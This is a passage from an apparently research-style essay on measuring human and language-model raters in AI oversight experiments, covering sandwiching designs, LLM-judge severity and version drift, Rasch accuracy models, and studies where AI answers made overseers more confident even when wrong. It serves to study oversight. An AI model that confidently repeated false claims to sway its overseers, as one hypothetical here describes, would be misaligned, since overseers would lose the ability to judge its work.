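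Attri and colleagues see the improvement as validation of their evaluation framework, and credit clearer guidelines for some of it. The discussions may well have corrected real oversights, especially on faithfulness, where raters could check the product data. The researchers could have tested whether the raters had learned a better standard by having them grade new summaries alone. If agreement stayed near .86, the raters had at least come to share a standard, and checking the new grades against the product data would show whether it was also more accurate. Any panel that discusses its grades should keep the original ones, because they are the only record of what each expert thought independently.

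### Training overseers without teaching the answers

Training overseers on expert-graded reports creates a further problem in oversight experiments. In the design by Bowman and colleagues, overseers may not use any help from the experts until the end. The training breaks this rule, even if the experts never speak to the overseers. For example, if an expert's note on a benchmark report explains that a chemical yield above 100% means something has gone wrong, every overseer learns a check they might not have known.

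Training is meant to produce this kind of transfer. Gorman and Rentsch (2009), in *Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness Using Performance Schema Accuracy*, found that training moved raters' ideas of good performance closer to a reference standard, and that raters whose ideas were closer to it also graded more accurately. This is desirable in an exam, but in an oversight experiment it means that the overseers' grades partly measure how well they absorbed the experts' judgement. The result may then be weak evidence about the situation the experiment is meant to represent, in which no expert can prepare training examples.

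McCaffrey and colleagues describe a social studies test whose raters need a college degree, but not necessarily in social studies, so the training materials teach the subject knowledge they may lack. An oversight experiment has to leave out this part of the training but keep the part that teaches the rating scale.

Overseers can practise on a different subject from the one they will grade. McCaffrey and colleagues allow a qualifying test to use answers to another task if the rubric is general and needs no specific knowledge. Overseers who will grade chemistry reports could practise on reports about planning a family holiday or choosing a used car. They can judge these without expert help, and the examples can still show what separates a 3 from a 7 and when to use a 1. Giving overseers only the written scale may not be enough. *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*,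 a study of people who work with search dogs, found that a list of benchmarks alone was insufficient for at least some raters.

During the experiment, researchers can include expert-graded reports to measure the overseers' accuracy, but they shouldn't tell the overseers how they did until all the grading is finished, because feedback after each of these reports would gradually teach them the experts' standard.

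Even training on holiday plans may improve the grading of chemistry reports, for example by reminding people to check sources. The researchers can measure this by randomly assigning some overseers to no training, both with and without the AI assistant. Suppose the overseers' grades differ from the experts' by 2.4 points on average with neither training nor an assistant, by 1.9 with training alone, and by 1.6 with both. Comparing only the first and last groups would suggest that the assistant reduced the difference by 0.8 points, when it reduced it by only 0.3 beyond the effect of training.

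## Language models measured as raters

Human raters can grade only a few long reports in common, because each extra grade takes hours. A language model can grade every report several times in much less time. When every model grades every report, the design is fully crossed, so each model's average grade shows how severe it is compared with the others, without a Rasch model to adjust for missing grades.

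Language models don't get tired. If each piece of work is sent in a separate request, the five-hundredth grade doesn't depend on the 499 before it. A setting called *temperature* controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of words. At temperature 0, a model usually gives the same text nearly the same grade every time. The main drawback is that the developer can replace or withdraw the model, so the grading standard can change overnight rather than drift over weeks, as a human panel's may.

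### Twelve models and 2,377 essays

Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli used these advantages in an August 2026 audit, *LLM Judges as Raters*. The audit covered Claude Sonnet 4, 4.5 and 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon's Nova Lite, Nova 2 Lite and Nova Pro, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick, and Qwen3 32B. Newer models have come out since, so the general pattern matters more than the figures for any one model.

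The models graded 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam, whose essays are graded on five criteria worth 200 points each. Each practice essay had one set of human scores, taken from essay-correction websites. All the models except Sonnet 4 also graded 1,400 English essays, each with grades from two trained raters. Each model graded each of its essays three times. Including extra tests, the audit took 110,571 requests and cost about $460.

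The table shows results for seven of the models on the Portuguese essays. The typical error is the root mean square difference from the human scores. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows the error that would remain if each model's average score matched the human average.

| Model | Average difference from human scores | Correlation with human scores | Typical error | Typical error without the average difference |
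|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | .50 | 183 | 181 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | .50 | 165 | 163 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | .51 | 170 | 161 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | .51 | 186 | 156 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | .56 | 216 | 158 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | .47 | 216 | 157 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | .53 | 243 | 153 |

The most lenient and the harshest model were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale, but the correlations for all twelve models lay between .47 and .56. Llama 3.3 and Sonnet 4.6 would have seemed nearly interchangeable by correlation alone. Sonnet 4.6 had the largest error of the twelve before the correction and the smallest after it. The corrected errors are too close to identify a best model, but they show that harshness alone is a poor reason to reject one.

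On the English essays, all eleven models were harsher than the human raters. The harshest and most lenient models differed by 15% to 33% of the score range, depending on the set of essays, while the two human raters' averages differed by about 1%. Sunkavalli estimates that severity varied 8 to 15 times as much among the models as among trained raters. This ratio depends on a single pair of human raters per set, and trained raters can differ far more than these pairs did. The harshest and most lenient TestDaF raters were 1.23 points apart, which was 41% of that test's score range.

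A model's severity also depended on the task. Llama 3.3 was the most lenient model on the Portuguese essays but slightly harsher than Sonnet 4.6 on the English ones. Rewording the instructions barely changed the models' severity ranking in Portuguese (rank correlation of .89) but changed it considerably in English (.56). Anyone who wants to correct for a model's severity should therefore measure it on the same kind of work with the same instructions.

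### Why repeated grading doesn't make a grade correct

Sunkavalli divided the variation in the Portuguese grades into six components.

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Essay | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Essay topic | 836 | 3.5% |
| Severity of the model | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Model × essay | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Model × topic | 245 | 1.0% |
| Repeated runs | 1,877 | 7.8% |

The last four components are error if we want a grade that doesn't depend on which model we use. They add up to 9,641, so a single grade typically lies about 98 points from the average grade that many such models would give. Running the same model $k$ times divides only the 1,877 component by $k$. Three runs reduce the typical error to 92 points, and a hundred reduce it to 88. One run from each of three models would reduce it to 57.

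We can also calculate this from the correlation between errors. Two runs of one model share 7,764 of the 9,641 units of error variance, so their errors correlate at about .81. Ten such runs give about as much information as 1.2 independent grades, by the formula used earlier for halo. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, also found across four sets of judgments that pooling a model's repeated answers added little when the errors were correlated.

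Even a large panel of models can be wrong on average. The twelve models' scores averaged 88 points below the human scores, and adding more models of the same kind would only make the estimate of that lower standard more precise. A hundred runs of Sonnet 4.6 would give a very stable grade, but it would still be 189 points below the human grade on average.

A consistency coefficient can hide this because it usually counts only differences between runs as error. Nine of the twelve models reached a dependability of .80 with one run, and the other three needed two. Much of the variation between runs came from the audit's temperature setting of 0.7. At temperature 0, one model became completely consistent, but no model's average severity changed by more than 9 points.

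Another of Sunkavalli's predictions, that the best model would be as accurate as a second trained rater, held for only one of the four sets of English essays. On that set, which consisted of long narratives, the model did slightly better than the second person. It was less accurate on the other three. On one six-level scale, for example, its typical error was 0.85 points, compared with 0.63 between the two human raters.

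### What happens when the version changes

The audit included five pairs of older and newer models. The table shows the changes in average grade on the Portuguese essays and in weighted kappa. Some differences are a point off because of rounding.

| Change of version | Change in average grade | Difference from human average, before and after | Agreement with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | −101, −56 | Rose |
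| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −56, −189 | Fell |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −127, −147 | Fell slightly |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | −148, −23 | Rose |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | +30, −40 | No clear change |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain. Sunkavalli's hypothesis of "silent drift", in which severity changes while agreement stays the same, failed because agreement changed in four of the five pairs. Weighted kappa rose when a model's average moved towards the human average and fell when it moved away, which makes sense because kappa penalises large differences. Llama's average went from 30 points above the human average to 40 below, so its grades changed a lot but their distance from the human average hardly did. A team that monitored only kappa could have missed that change. Correlation would have been even less useful, because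 it rose from .51 to .53 when Sonnet's grades fell by 133 points.

The other failed hypothesis was that correcting for severity would change which models agreed best with people. Sixteen pairs of models swapped places, but the largest difference in kappa was .029, and chance could produce one of .107. This is weak evidence that severity doesn't matter for choosing a model. The twelve models' kappas ranged only from .18 to .38, so the test could have detected only very large reversals.

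Newer models were not consistently harsher or more lenient. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) also reports this, along with a more serious failure. When Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1 as the grader of a fixed set of proposals, 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30% changed. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so at most 7% could have scored higher, and most of the top 30% must have been chosen from among tied proposals. No correction for severity could restore the lost distinctions between them. Yang and colleagues compared successive releases of MiniMax models and found no reliable improvement.

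A change in the grading model's version can look like a difference between AI systems if it happens after one system's reports are graded and before another's are, just as drift in a human panel can. To guard against this, a team can have the new version regrade some old reports. In the audit, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. The difference between two versions' grades had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points across essays, so the average difference over 20 essays had a standard error of roughly 11 to 23 points. That is precise enough to detect a shift of 45 points or more, but detecting the 19-point shift between the Opus versions took about 100 essays.

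This check needs no expert grades, so it is practical for long reports, but the team must have saved the old version's grades. During the audit, the provider cut off access to Sonnet 4, so that model graded no English essays.

A model that stays the same can also become less accurate if the work it grades changes. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this *judge drift* and attributes it to changes in users' behaviour, in an application's policies or in the mix of cases. Detecting it requires new reports with new expert grades, because the model would still give old reports the same grades as before.

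### What anchor essays can repair

Sunkavalli shifted each model's grades to match the human average on a set of human-scored anchor essays, then measured the error on other essays.

| Essays with human scores | Typical error on other essays |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| 10 | 167 |
| 30 | 162 |
| 100 | 160 |

The first ten essays provided most of the benefit. With 100 essays, stretching the grades as well as shifting them reduced the error to 154, but this was not a clear improvement. A more flexible method, which matched the whole distribution of grades, did worse (178). The remaining error includes each model's disagreements with people about particular essays and any mistakes in the human scores.

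The correction matters most near a pass mark. Judged by the human scores, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays at a pass mark of 600. After a correction based on 100 essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about one decision in four was still wrong.

A single shift also assumes that a model is equally harsh on good and bad work. On the Portuguese essays, the models averaged 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth and 216 points below them for the strongest fifth. Some of this is a statistical artefact. An essay may be in the top fifth partly because its human rater was generous, so almost any second rater would give it a lower score. The English essays allow a fairer test, because one human rater's grades can be used to sort the essays and the other's can be compared with the models'. In two of the four English sets, the models were still harsher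 on strong essays than on weak ones. The third set showed no such pattern, and in the fourth, the long narratives, the models were harsher on weak essays. Anyone who uses a single shift should therefore check it separately on good and bad work.

### A comparison of halo that reversed

In Sunkavalli's planned comparison, the average correlation between residuals was .26 for the models on the Portuguese essays and .15 for trained human raters on two sets of English essays. The models seemed to show more halo, but the essays, the criteria and the language all differed.

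Sunkavalli then had eleven models grade the same two English sets on the same criteria as the human raters. The result reversed when Sunkavalli analysed the human and model grades together.

| Essays | Models (median) | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| English set 7 | .19 | .36 and .47 |
| English set 8 | .37 | .53 and .59 |

The human grades were the same in both comparisons, but the estimates of human halo rose from between .00 and .26 to between .36 and .59, probably because residuals depend on which other raters are in the analysis. With only two people, their own grades determine the estimated quality of each essay, which limits how far their residuals can all have the same sign. With eleven models and two people, the estimates mostly reflect the models' grades. If the people grade an essay higher than the models do, their residuals will be positive on every criterion at once, which looks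 like halo. The second comparison may therefore exaggerate human halo. Sunkavalli considers the question open and notes that the second test might never have been run if the first had given the opposite result.

The test of a remedy for halo is easier to interpret because it compares each model with itself. Six of the cheaper models graded 125 Portuguese essays with a separate request for each criterion. Their median halo fell from .31 to .16, and five of the six improved. This method takes five requests per essay instead of one.

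### Nine models on a human scale

In *Rating the Raters*, Pratik Sachdeva and Nathan Boudol placed nine language models on a scale already set by human ratings. More than 11,000 people had rated social media comments on ten questions, ranging from whether a comment was respectful to whether it called for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol kept the estimates from those ratings of how hateful each comment was and how hard each question was to endorse. They then estimated only the models' severity and thresholds, using 70 comments that each had over 200 human ratings.

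The models were GPT-5.4, GPT-OSS 120B, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B, Grok 4.1, MiniMax M2.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5. All nine were less severe than the median person, meaning they were more likely to rate a comment as hateful. GPT-5.4 had a severity of −0.18 logits and Llama 3.3 had −1.27. For the same comment and question, Llama's odds of choosing the next more hateful answer were therefore about three times as high as GPT-5.4's. In a larger group of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe, with a correlation of .52.

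These averages don't show how the models' severity varied between questions. The models applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than their overall severity would predict, but were generally less ready to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence. For a comment that used profanity and told an immigrant to learn the language, 65% of people called it dehumanising, compared with only 22% of the models' answers. Reversing the order of the questions cut GPT-OSS 120B's odds of choosing a more hateful answer by almost half, but had no clear effect on the most capable models.

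On a good scale, each step up should be harder than the one before. In a separate analysis of 5,990 comments, Sachdeva and Boudol found that the models' thresholds for these steps were out of order on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. On a three-grade scale with thresholds of +1 and −1, for example, a comment in the middle of the scale would receive the three grades with probabilities of .42, .16 and .42. The middle grade is never the most likely at any level of hatefulness, so the raters are in effect using two grades.

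Agreement statistics don't reveal this problem, because raters who all skip the same grades can still agree with each other. On the violence question, the models' agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of .76. However, the models may not be the main cause, and the wording of the questions is probably part of the problem. The people who built the human scale had already reduced these three questions to two answer options each. For the genocide question, they did so because human raters had not used the five options as intended.

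### Ten models and thirty students

*Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2025) examined grades for 120 short texts by 30 students, the same kind of AP Chinese data that Song and colleagues analysed. The ten models, all now old, were ChatGPT 3.5, 4 and 4o, OpenAI o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5, 1.5 Pro and 2.0, and DeepSeek V3 and R1.

For overall grades, the models' severity ranged from −0.37 logits for ChatGPT 3.5 to 1.25 for Gemini 2.0. The two human raters also differed noticeably from each other, at −0.81 and −0.20. The human raters had the lowest infit, about 0.6, and Jiao and colleagues suggest this might indicate a slight central tendency. Infit is a poor test for central tendency, however, and a simpler explanation is that the human grades contained less noise. Song and colleagues found much smaller residual components for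 human raters than for models in such texts.

One of the human raters also prepared the examples that taught the models how to grade, so the models' agreement with that rater isn't fully independent. The first version of the study recommended three of the models, but the journal version, *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring* (2026), warns that the sample is too small to rank them.

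### Which cases are hard to grade?

In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Longwei Cong and colleagues had 17 open models rate 1,600 AI-written news summaries that eight people had already rated. The summaries were short, at most 133 words. The models were also small, with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, and came from the Qwen, Phi, Llama, Gemma, Ministral and OpenChat families.

Cong and colleagues fitted one Rasch model to the human ratings and another to the machine ratings, and the two sets of quality estimates correlated at .37. When they used only the three human experts and the seven largest models, the rank correlation was .69, which suggests that much of the original disagreement came from weak models and less expert human raters.

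They also asked whether people and language models found the same cases hard. For each summary and criterion, they averaged the absolute residuals, which are the distances between the grades and the Rasch model's predictions. A case counted as hard if this average was large. Even between the experts and the larger language models, these averages correlated at only .09. Checking a summary's facts against the article was hard for the language models in 75% of cases and for people in 51%. Judging whether a summary was coherent was hard for the language models in 35% of cases and for people in 57%.

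If this pattern holds for larger models, it matters for long reports, because checking facts is a large part of grading them. It would also mean that disagreement among models is a poor guide to which reports need a human expert. However, the measure is based on residuals, which depend on how raters use the scale, so a case may look hard for one group only because that group spreads its grades more widely.

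*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) shows how much a rater's use of the scale can affect its agreement with experts. The median expert grade for fluency was 5 out of 5 for 86% of 1,600 summaries, so a rater who always gave a 5 would have matched the experts that often. Gemma 3 matched them only 13% of the time and Qwen 3.5 only 25%, mostly because both graded lower. Yet their unrounded scores, unlike a constant 5, contained some information about which summaries the experts preferred.

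### How a rubric changes the grader

In *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, Baek, Hur and Kim (2026) had four open models write treatment advice for 16 fictional patients with type 2 diabetes. Each model then graded all the advice in two ways. Without a rubric, it gave a score from 0 to 100 for each of seven questions, such as whether the dose was right. With a rubric written for the individual patient, it gave 0, 1 or 2 points for each required element, and the points were then converted to the same scale.

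| Model as rater | Average without rubric | Average with rubric | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 84.4 | 38.7 | −45.7 |
| GLM-5 | 76.0 | 51.2 | −24.8 |
| Nemotron | 73.0 | 50.7 | −22.3 |
| Qwen-3.5 | 71.5 | 40.7 | −30.8 |

Gemma-4 was the most lenient rater without the rubric and the harshest with it. A severity correction estimated under one method would therefore make Gemma-4's grades worse under the other. Nemotron also became less consistent, with the standard deviation between its repeated runs rising from 5.7 to 12.6 points, while Gemma-4's stayed at about 3.

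The rubric also helped the models distinguish advice written with reference documents from advice written without them. The gap between the two was 10 to 17 points without the rubric and 20 to 72 points with it. Baek and colleagues conclude that rubrics are necessary for this kind of grading. But the rubrics and the reference documents covered the same clinical criteria, so advice written with the documents was bound to do well on the rubric. The answer format changed together with the rubric, so the study can't separate their effects. No clinicians graded the advice, so it is unclear which set of grades was closer to expert judgement.

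Telling a model to be strict lowered the average score it gave by 1 to 3 points without the rubric and by 4 to 8 points with it. Asking it to reason step by step made almost no difference. General instructions to be strict seem to have little effect without specific criteria.

### From short texts to long AI-written reports

The student essays, Chinese texts and social media comments were all short texts written by people. Severity probably also differs between models and versions when they grade long reports, because that finding doesn't depend on length. The measured severities don't apply to long reports, since severity changed even between two sets of essays.

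A model that grades human writing accurately may not grade AI writing as accurately either. *BenGER* (2026) compared models with legal experts who had graded solutions to problems in German law. One test measured whether a model could replace a human reviewer, with .50 enough to pass. GPT-5.4 mini scored .60 on solutions written by people and 0 on solutions written by models. Its correlation with the expert's grades for the correctness of the result also fell, from .76 to .62. A team that validates its grader on human writing could therefore trust it too much on AI writing.

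Newer models do better on some AI-written work. In *InsightPro* (2026), GPT-6 Astra graded 72 AI-generated research ideas, and its grades correlated with those of human experts at .59, slightly above the .57 between the experts themselves. A higher correlation is possible. If the experts' grades are equally noisy, a rater who reproduced their shared opinion perfectly would correlate with each of them at the square root of .57, or about .75. An ordinary expert falls short of that because of noise, but a model with little noise could also fall short because its opinion differs somewhat from the experts'.

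*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) used material closer to long reports, having fifty people with relevant degrees compare ten pairs of AI-written research reports. GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual person 68% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 58% of the time. With only ten pairs, the 95% interval for the model's agreement runs from 54% to 80%, so the model may agree with a person no more often than another person does.

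Agreement can be much higher when the criteria are specific. *SecRespond* (2026) tested AI agents on responding to cyberattacks and graded their work at a series of checkpoints. Model grades correlated at .96 with a security expert's, and the three model raters differed mainly in strictness, which is comparatively easy to correct. Grading a long report also involves judgements that are hard to divide into checkpoints, such as whether the evidence supports the conclusion. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) points out that most evidence about model raters comes from short outputs, whereas an integrity check requires a model to read a long report, search many files and decide whether particular statements are supported.

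The main obstacle to repeating Sunkavalli's audit on long reports would be the time experts need for grading. Twelve models could each grade sixty reports three times with a total of 2,160 requests. But *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) found that an expert needed tens of hours to grade a single AI-written financial report. At 20 hours per report, two experts who each graded the same ten anchor reports would need 400 hours in total.

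## When the overseer, not the report, is being measured

An oversight experiment measures the differences between raters that an examination board removes as error. Differences between the reports interfere with this measurement, because someone who happens to receive four good reports will give high grades however strict an overseer they are.

### Turning the G-study around

Generalizability theory can treat the overseer as the object of measurement without new mathematics. In 1976 Cardinet, Tourneur and Allal pointed out that the theory is symmetric, meaning that any facet can be the object of measurement and the formulas written for persons carry over to it. *Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981) describes the four stages into which Cardinet and his colleagues divided a study. The researcher collects the grades, estimates the variance components, chooses the object of measurement,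 and then looks for a better design. Because that choice comes only at the third stage, the same grades and components can serve several purposes. In one of their examples, a school survey measured which educational objectives pupils had reached, and differences between pupils counted as error.

In the earlier example with four reports and three raters, the components were 2.89 for reports, 0.67 for severity and 1.33 for the residual. If the raters are now the object, the error in a rater's average grade is the residual divided by the number of reports, $n_p$:

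$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_r}{\sigma^2_r + \sigma^2_{pr}/n_p} = \frac{0.67}{0.67 + 1.33/4} = .67.$$

The same twelve grades measured the reports with a coefficient of .87. They measured the raters' severity less reliably because the raters differed less than the reports did. Adding reports would help to measure any one rater's severity, but adding raters would not.

| Reports per overseer | All overseers grade the same reports | Each overseer grades different reports |
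|---|---|---|
| 1 | .33 | .14 |
| 4 | .67 | .39 |
| 8 | .80 | .56 |
| 16 | .89 | .72 |

The values in the last column are lower because differences in report quality now also count as error. For the German essay raters, a reliability of .98 for differences in severity was a problem, but here we want a high value because it means the experiment can distinguish between overseers.

Even a perfectly reliable severity estimate would not tell us whether an overseer is right. For that we need the experts' grades.

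### Modelling closeness to the experts

Accuracy often can't be measured directly in live scoring, as *Evaluating the Quality of Ratings in Writing Assessment* (2012) notes, so testing programmes have to rely on approximations. A sandwiching experiment includes expert grades by design, so accuracy can be measured directly against them.

Engelhard (1996), in *Evaluating Rater Accuracy in Performance Assessments*, defined accuracy as the match between a rater's grades and those of an expert panel on the same benchmark papers. His data came from a high school writing test in Georgia, with 20 raters and 373 benchmark papers. The raters differed in accuracy, and some papers were easier to grade accurately than others. He gave a small example in which the ranking of the raters changed with the choice of papers, so a comparison of overseers can depend on which reports the experts graded.

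An accuracy model uses the same kind of equation as a severity model but a different outcome. Eckes (2020), in *Rater-Mediated Listening Assessment*, fitted both models to the same set of marks. Nine trained raters and one expert marked 200 candidates' answers right or wrong on 15 short questions in a German listening test. In the severity model, the outcome $x$ is 1 if the rater accepted the answer, while in the accuracy model, the outcome $y$ is 1 if the rater's mark matched the expert's.

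$$\ln\frac{P(x_{nij}=1)}{P(x_{nij}=0)} = \theta_n - \beta_i - \alpha_j, \qquad \ln\frac{P(y_{nij}=1)}{P(y_{nij}=0)} = \delta_n + \sigma_i + \lambda_j.$$

In the first equation, $\theta_n$ is the candidate's ability, $\beta_i$ the difficulty of the question and $\alpha_j$ the rater's severity. In the second, $\delta_n$ and $\sigma_i$ describe how easy it is to mark that candidate and that question accurately, and $\lambda_j$ is the rater's accuracy. The second equation has no term for the candidate's ability, and is used to measure the raters.

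The raters agreed with the expert on 92.8% of the marks. Four of them show how the two models differ:

| Rater | Severity (expert = 0) | Accuracy (logits) | Agreement with the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.19 | 3.28 | 95% |
| 8 | −0.02 | 3.15 | 94% |
| 1 | 0.26 | 2.86 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.19 | 2.79 | 92% |

Raters 9 and 3 were equally severe, but Rater 9 was the most accurate of the nine raters and Rater 3 was the least accurate. This can happen because opposite mistakes cancel out in a severity estimate. A rater who wrongly accepts ten answers and wrongly rejects ten others looks exactly as severe as the expert.

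The accuracy model has the opposite weakness, since it does not record whether a grade is too high or too low. Like a test of exact agreement, it treats an overseer who is always one point too low the same as one who is randomly one point too high or too low. Wolfe, Jiao and Song (2015), in *A Family of Rater Accuracy Models*, found that such models detect severity and inaccuracy but cannot tell them apart, and that they miss central tendency. Ordinary Rasch models distinguished all three, but they do not use true scores and may mislead when all the grades share the same trend. Wang, Engelhard and Wolfe, in *Evaluating Rater Accuracy in Rater-Mediated Assessments Using an Unfolding Model*, recover the direction of mistakes by separating grades above the expert's from grades below it.

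*A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) proposes measuring raters by the rate at which their chance of passing a piece of work rises with the writer's ability, without comparing them with an expert. In the simple pass-or-fail Rasch model, this rate is $P(1-P)$, which is .25 for work with an even chance of passing but only about .05 for work that the rater passes 95% of the time. A very lenient overseer scores badly on ordinary reports because nearly all of them pass. Like a severity estimate, though, the index can't reveal a mistake that all the overseers make.

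### An assistant that adds two points

In an invented example, experts give four reports scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8. One group of overseers grades the same reports without an AI assistant, and a parallel group grades them with one.

| Report | Experts | Unaided | Aided | Aided, minus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| D | 8 | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| Average error | | 0 | +2 | 0 |
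| Root mean squared error | | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The assistant doubled the overseers' root mean squared error, but the aided group's error falls to zero once we subtract its leniency. Both figures are correct because the mean squared error is the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors, which is 0 + 1 for the unaided group and 4 + 0 for the aided group.

If the grades are used only to decide which report is better, the subtraction is right. The aided overseers put all four reports in the experts' order, while the unaided ones could not separate A from B or C from D.

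With a pass mark of 6, the experts and the unaided overseers would pass only C and D. The aided overseers would also pass B, which the experts gave a 4, and the subtraction hides this harm. With a pass mark of 4, the unaided overseers would wrongly fail B, and the aided overseers would wrongly pass A. The second mistake is more serious if passing a bad report is worse than failing an adequate one.

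It also matters whether anyone could make the correction outside the experiment. Finding out that the aided grades are two points too high requires expert grades for similar reports. A company with a few expert-graded reports could subtract the two points, so the corrected error describes what it would get. Sandwiching is supposed to represent the situation where no expert can judge the work, and in that situation nobody would know what to subtract. I would publish both the corrected and uncorrected errors, with the average error next to them.

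Two versions of the correction are wrong for any purpose. One estimates the leniency from the same few reports it then corrects. Even if the errors were pure chance, subtracting their average over four reports would still remove a quarter of the mean squared error on average.

The other gives each overseer a single severity for both conditions, as a routine Rasch analysis would. Suppose the same people had produced both sets of grades. Their average error over all eight grades would be +1, so the analysis would subtract one point from every grade. The unaided grades would become 2, 2, 6 and 6, with a root mean squared error of 1.4, and the aided grades would become 3, 5, 7 and 9, with an error of 1. The assistant now appears to help, but only because the correction has subtracted half of the aided grades' leniency from the unaided grades.

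### When the experts are wrong

Experts who are too harsh by one point cause the same reversal. If the reports really deserved a 3, 5, 7 and 9, the unaided grades would be off by 1.4 and the aided grades by 1, so the assistant would have improved the overseers' judgement. An accuracy model can't detect this, because it treats the expert grades as correct.

Random errors in the expert grades distort the comparison less. If they are independent of the overseers' errors, they add the same amount to both groups' mean squared errors. With the residual variance of 1.33 from the earlier example, using one expert would raise the two figures from 1 and 4 to 2.33 and 5.33, and averaging three experts would raise them to 1.44 and 4.44. The difference stays at 3, so it's better to compare mean squared errors than their square roots. The errors are no longer independent if the experts consult the same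 assistant as the overseers. Both may then make the same mistakes, which would make the aided group look more accurate than it is.

Experts disagree about AI-written research. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, had three experts judge the output of AI systems that carried out social science studies, and the average kappa between pairs was .67. That is substantial agreement, but a single expert would still have been a weak standard. Eckes used only one expert, who had also helped write the rater manual and selected, trained and monitored the other raters, so high agreement with that person partly shows how well the training worked.

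Zhou and colleagues describe expert evaluation as an approximate upper bound on what overseers can achieve, but the analysis treats it as a strict one. If an aided overseer finds an invented citation that all three experts missed and lowers the grade, the accuracy model counts the lower grade as a mistake. The experts should therefore recheck the reports with the largest disagreements, without knowing which grades came from aided overseers. They should also recheck some reports on which everyone agreed, because rechecking only the disagreements would favour the overseers.

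### When severity depends on the condition

Psychometricians speak of *differential rater functioning* when a rater's severity changes with the circumstances. In Eckes's data, Rater 4 accepted 92 answers to one question, where the model predicted about 120 from that rater's usual severity. In an oversight experiment, the circumstance of interest is whether the overseer has assistance. For a single overall grade, we can write

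$$\ln\frac{P_{njck}}{P_{njc(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \alpha_j - \gamma_c - \omega_{jc} - \tau_k,$$

where $\gamma_c$ is the average change in severity under condition $c$, and $\omega_{jc}$ is the further change for overseer $j$. We need both terms. If an assistant makes one overseer two points more lenient and another two points harsher, the average change is zero, although the assistant has strongly affected both.

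The effect may also depend on the report. An assistant might make overseers more lenient only towards reports with false claims, for instance by confidently repeating those claims. An average over all reports would understate this effect, and could almost hide it if most reports were sound.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how people judge answers from an AI system they know is usually right. The questions had two possible answers, so the study has no grades and no severity in the usual sense. The closest equivalent to leniency is readiness to accept the AI's answer.

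In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a probability for each answer, talked to GPT-3.5, and then gave a new probability. The AI's answer, which the researchers had collected beforehand, was right for three of the four questions. Before the conversation, a random half of the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers.

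| | Conversation only | Arguments for both sides, then conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | .69 | .73 |
| Average shift towards the AI's answer, in log odds | 1.60 | 1.07 |

For someone who started at 50%, these shifts would raise the probability of the AI's answer to 83% and 74%. Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards, but they would have been right 75% of the time if they had simply accepted the AI's answers. The arguments made no significant difference to the overall improvement. In an exploratory analysis, however, people who had read the arguments were more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong, so the arguments had an effect that depended on whether the AI was right and was not visible in the overall comparison.

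The conversations make this harder to interpret. Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the cases where the AI's original answer was wrong, but in 20 of these, GPT-3.5 had given the right answer during the conversation. The participants in those 20 cases may have trusted the AI as much as everyone else did.

The second experiment removed this ambiguity by showing everyone fixed written answers from GPT-4, which were again right 75% of the time. The 106 participants were freelancers in the United Kingdom. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half the participants also received a list of AI-generated research questions to help them check the answer.

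The lists didn't improve accuracy, which was .73 with them and .74 without them (p = .19). In the first wave of participants, the group with the lists did slightly worse (.72 against .74, p = .027), but the difference disappeared in the second wave, after changes to the instructions and the addition of a bonus for correct answers. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. In both groups, people became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have gained confidence in the conclusion whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. If so, a mostly accurate report with a wrong conclusion would give an overseer many chances to become more confident in that conclusion.

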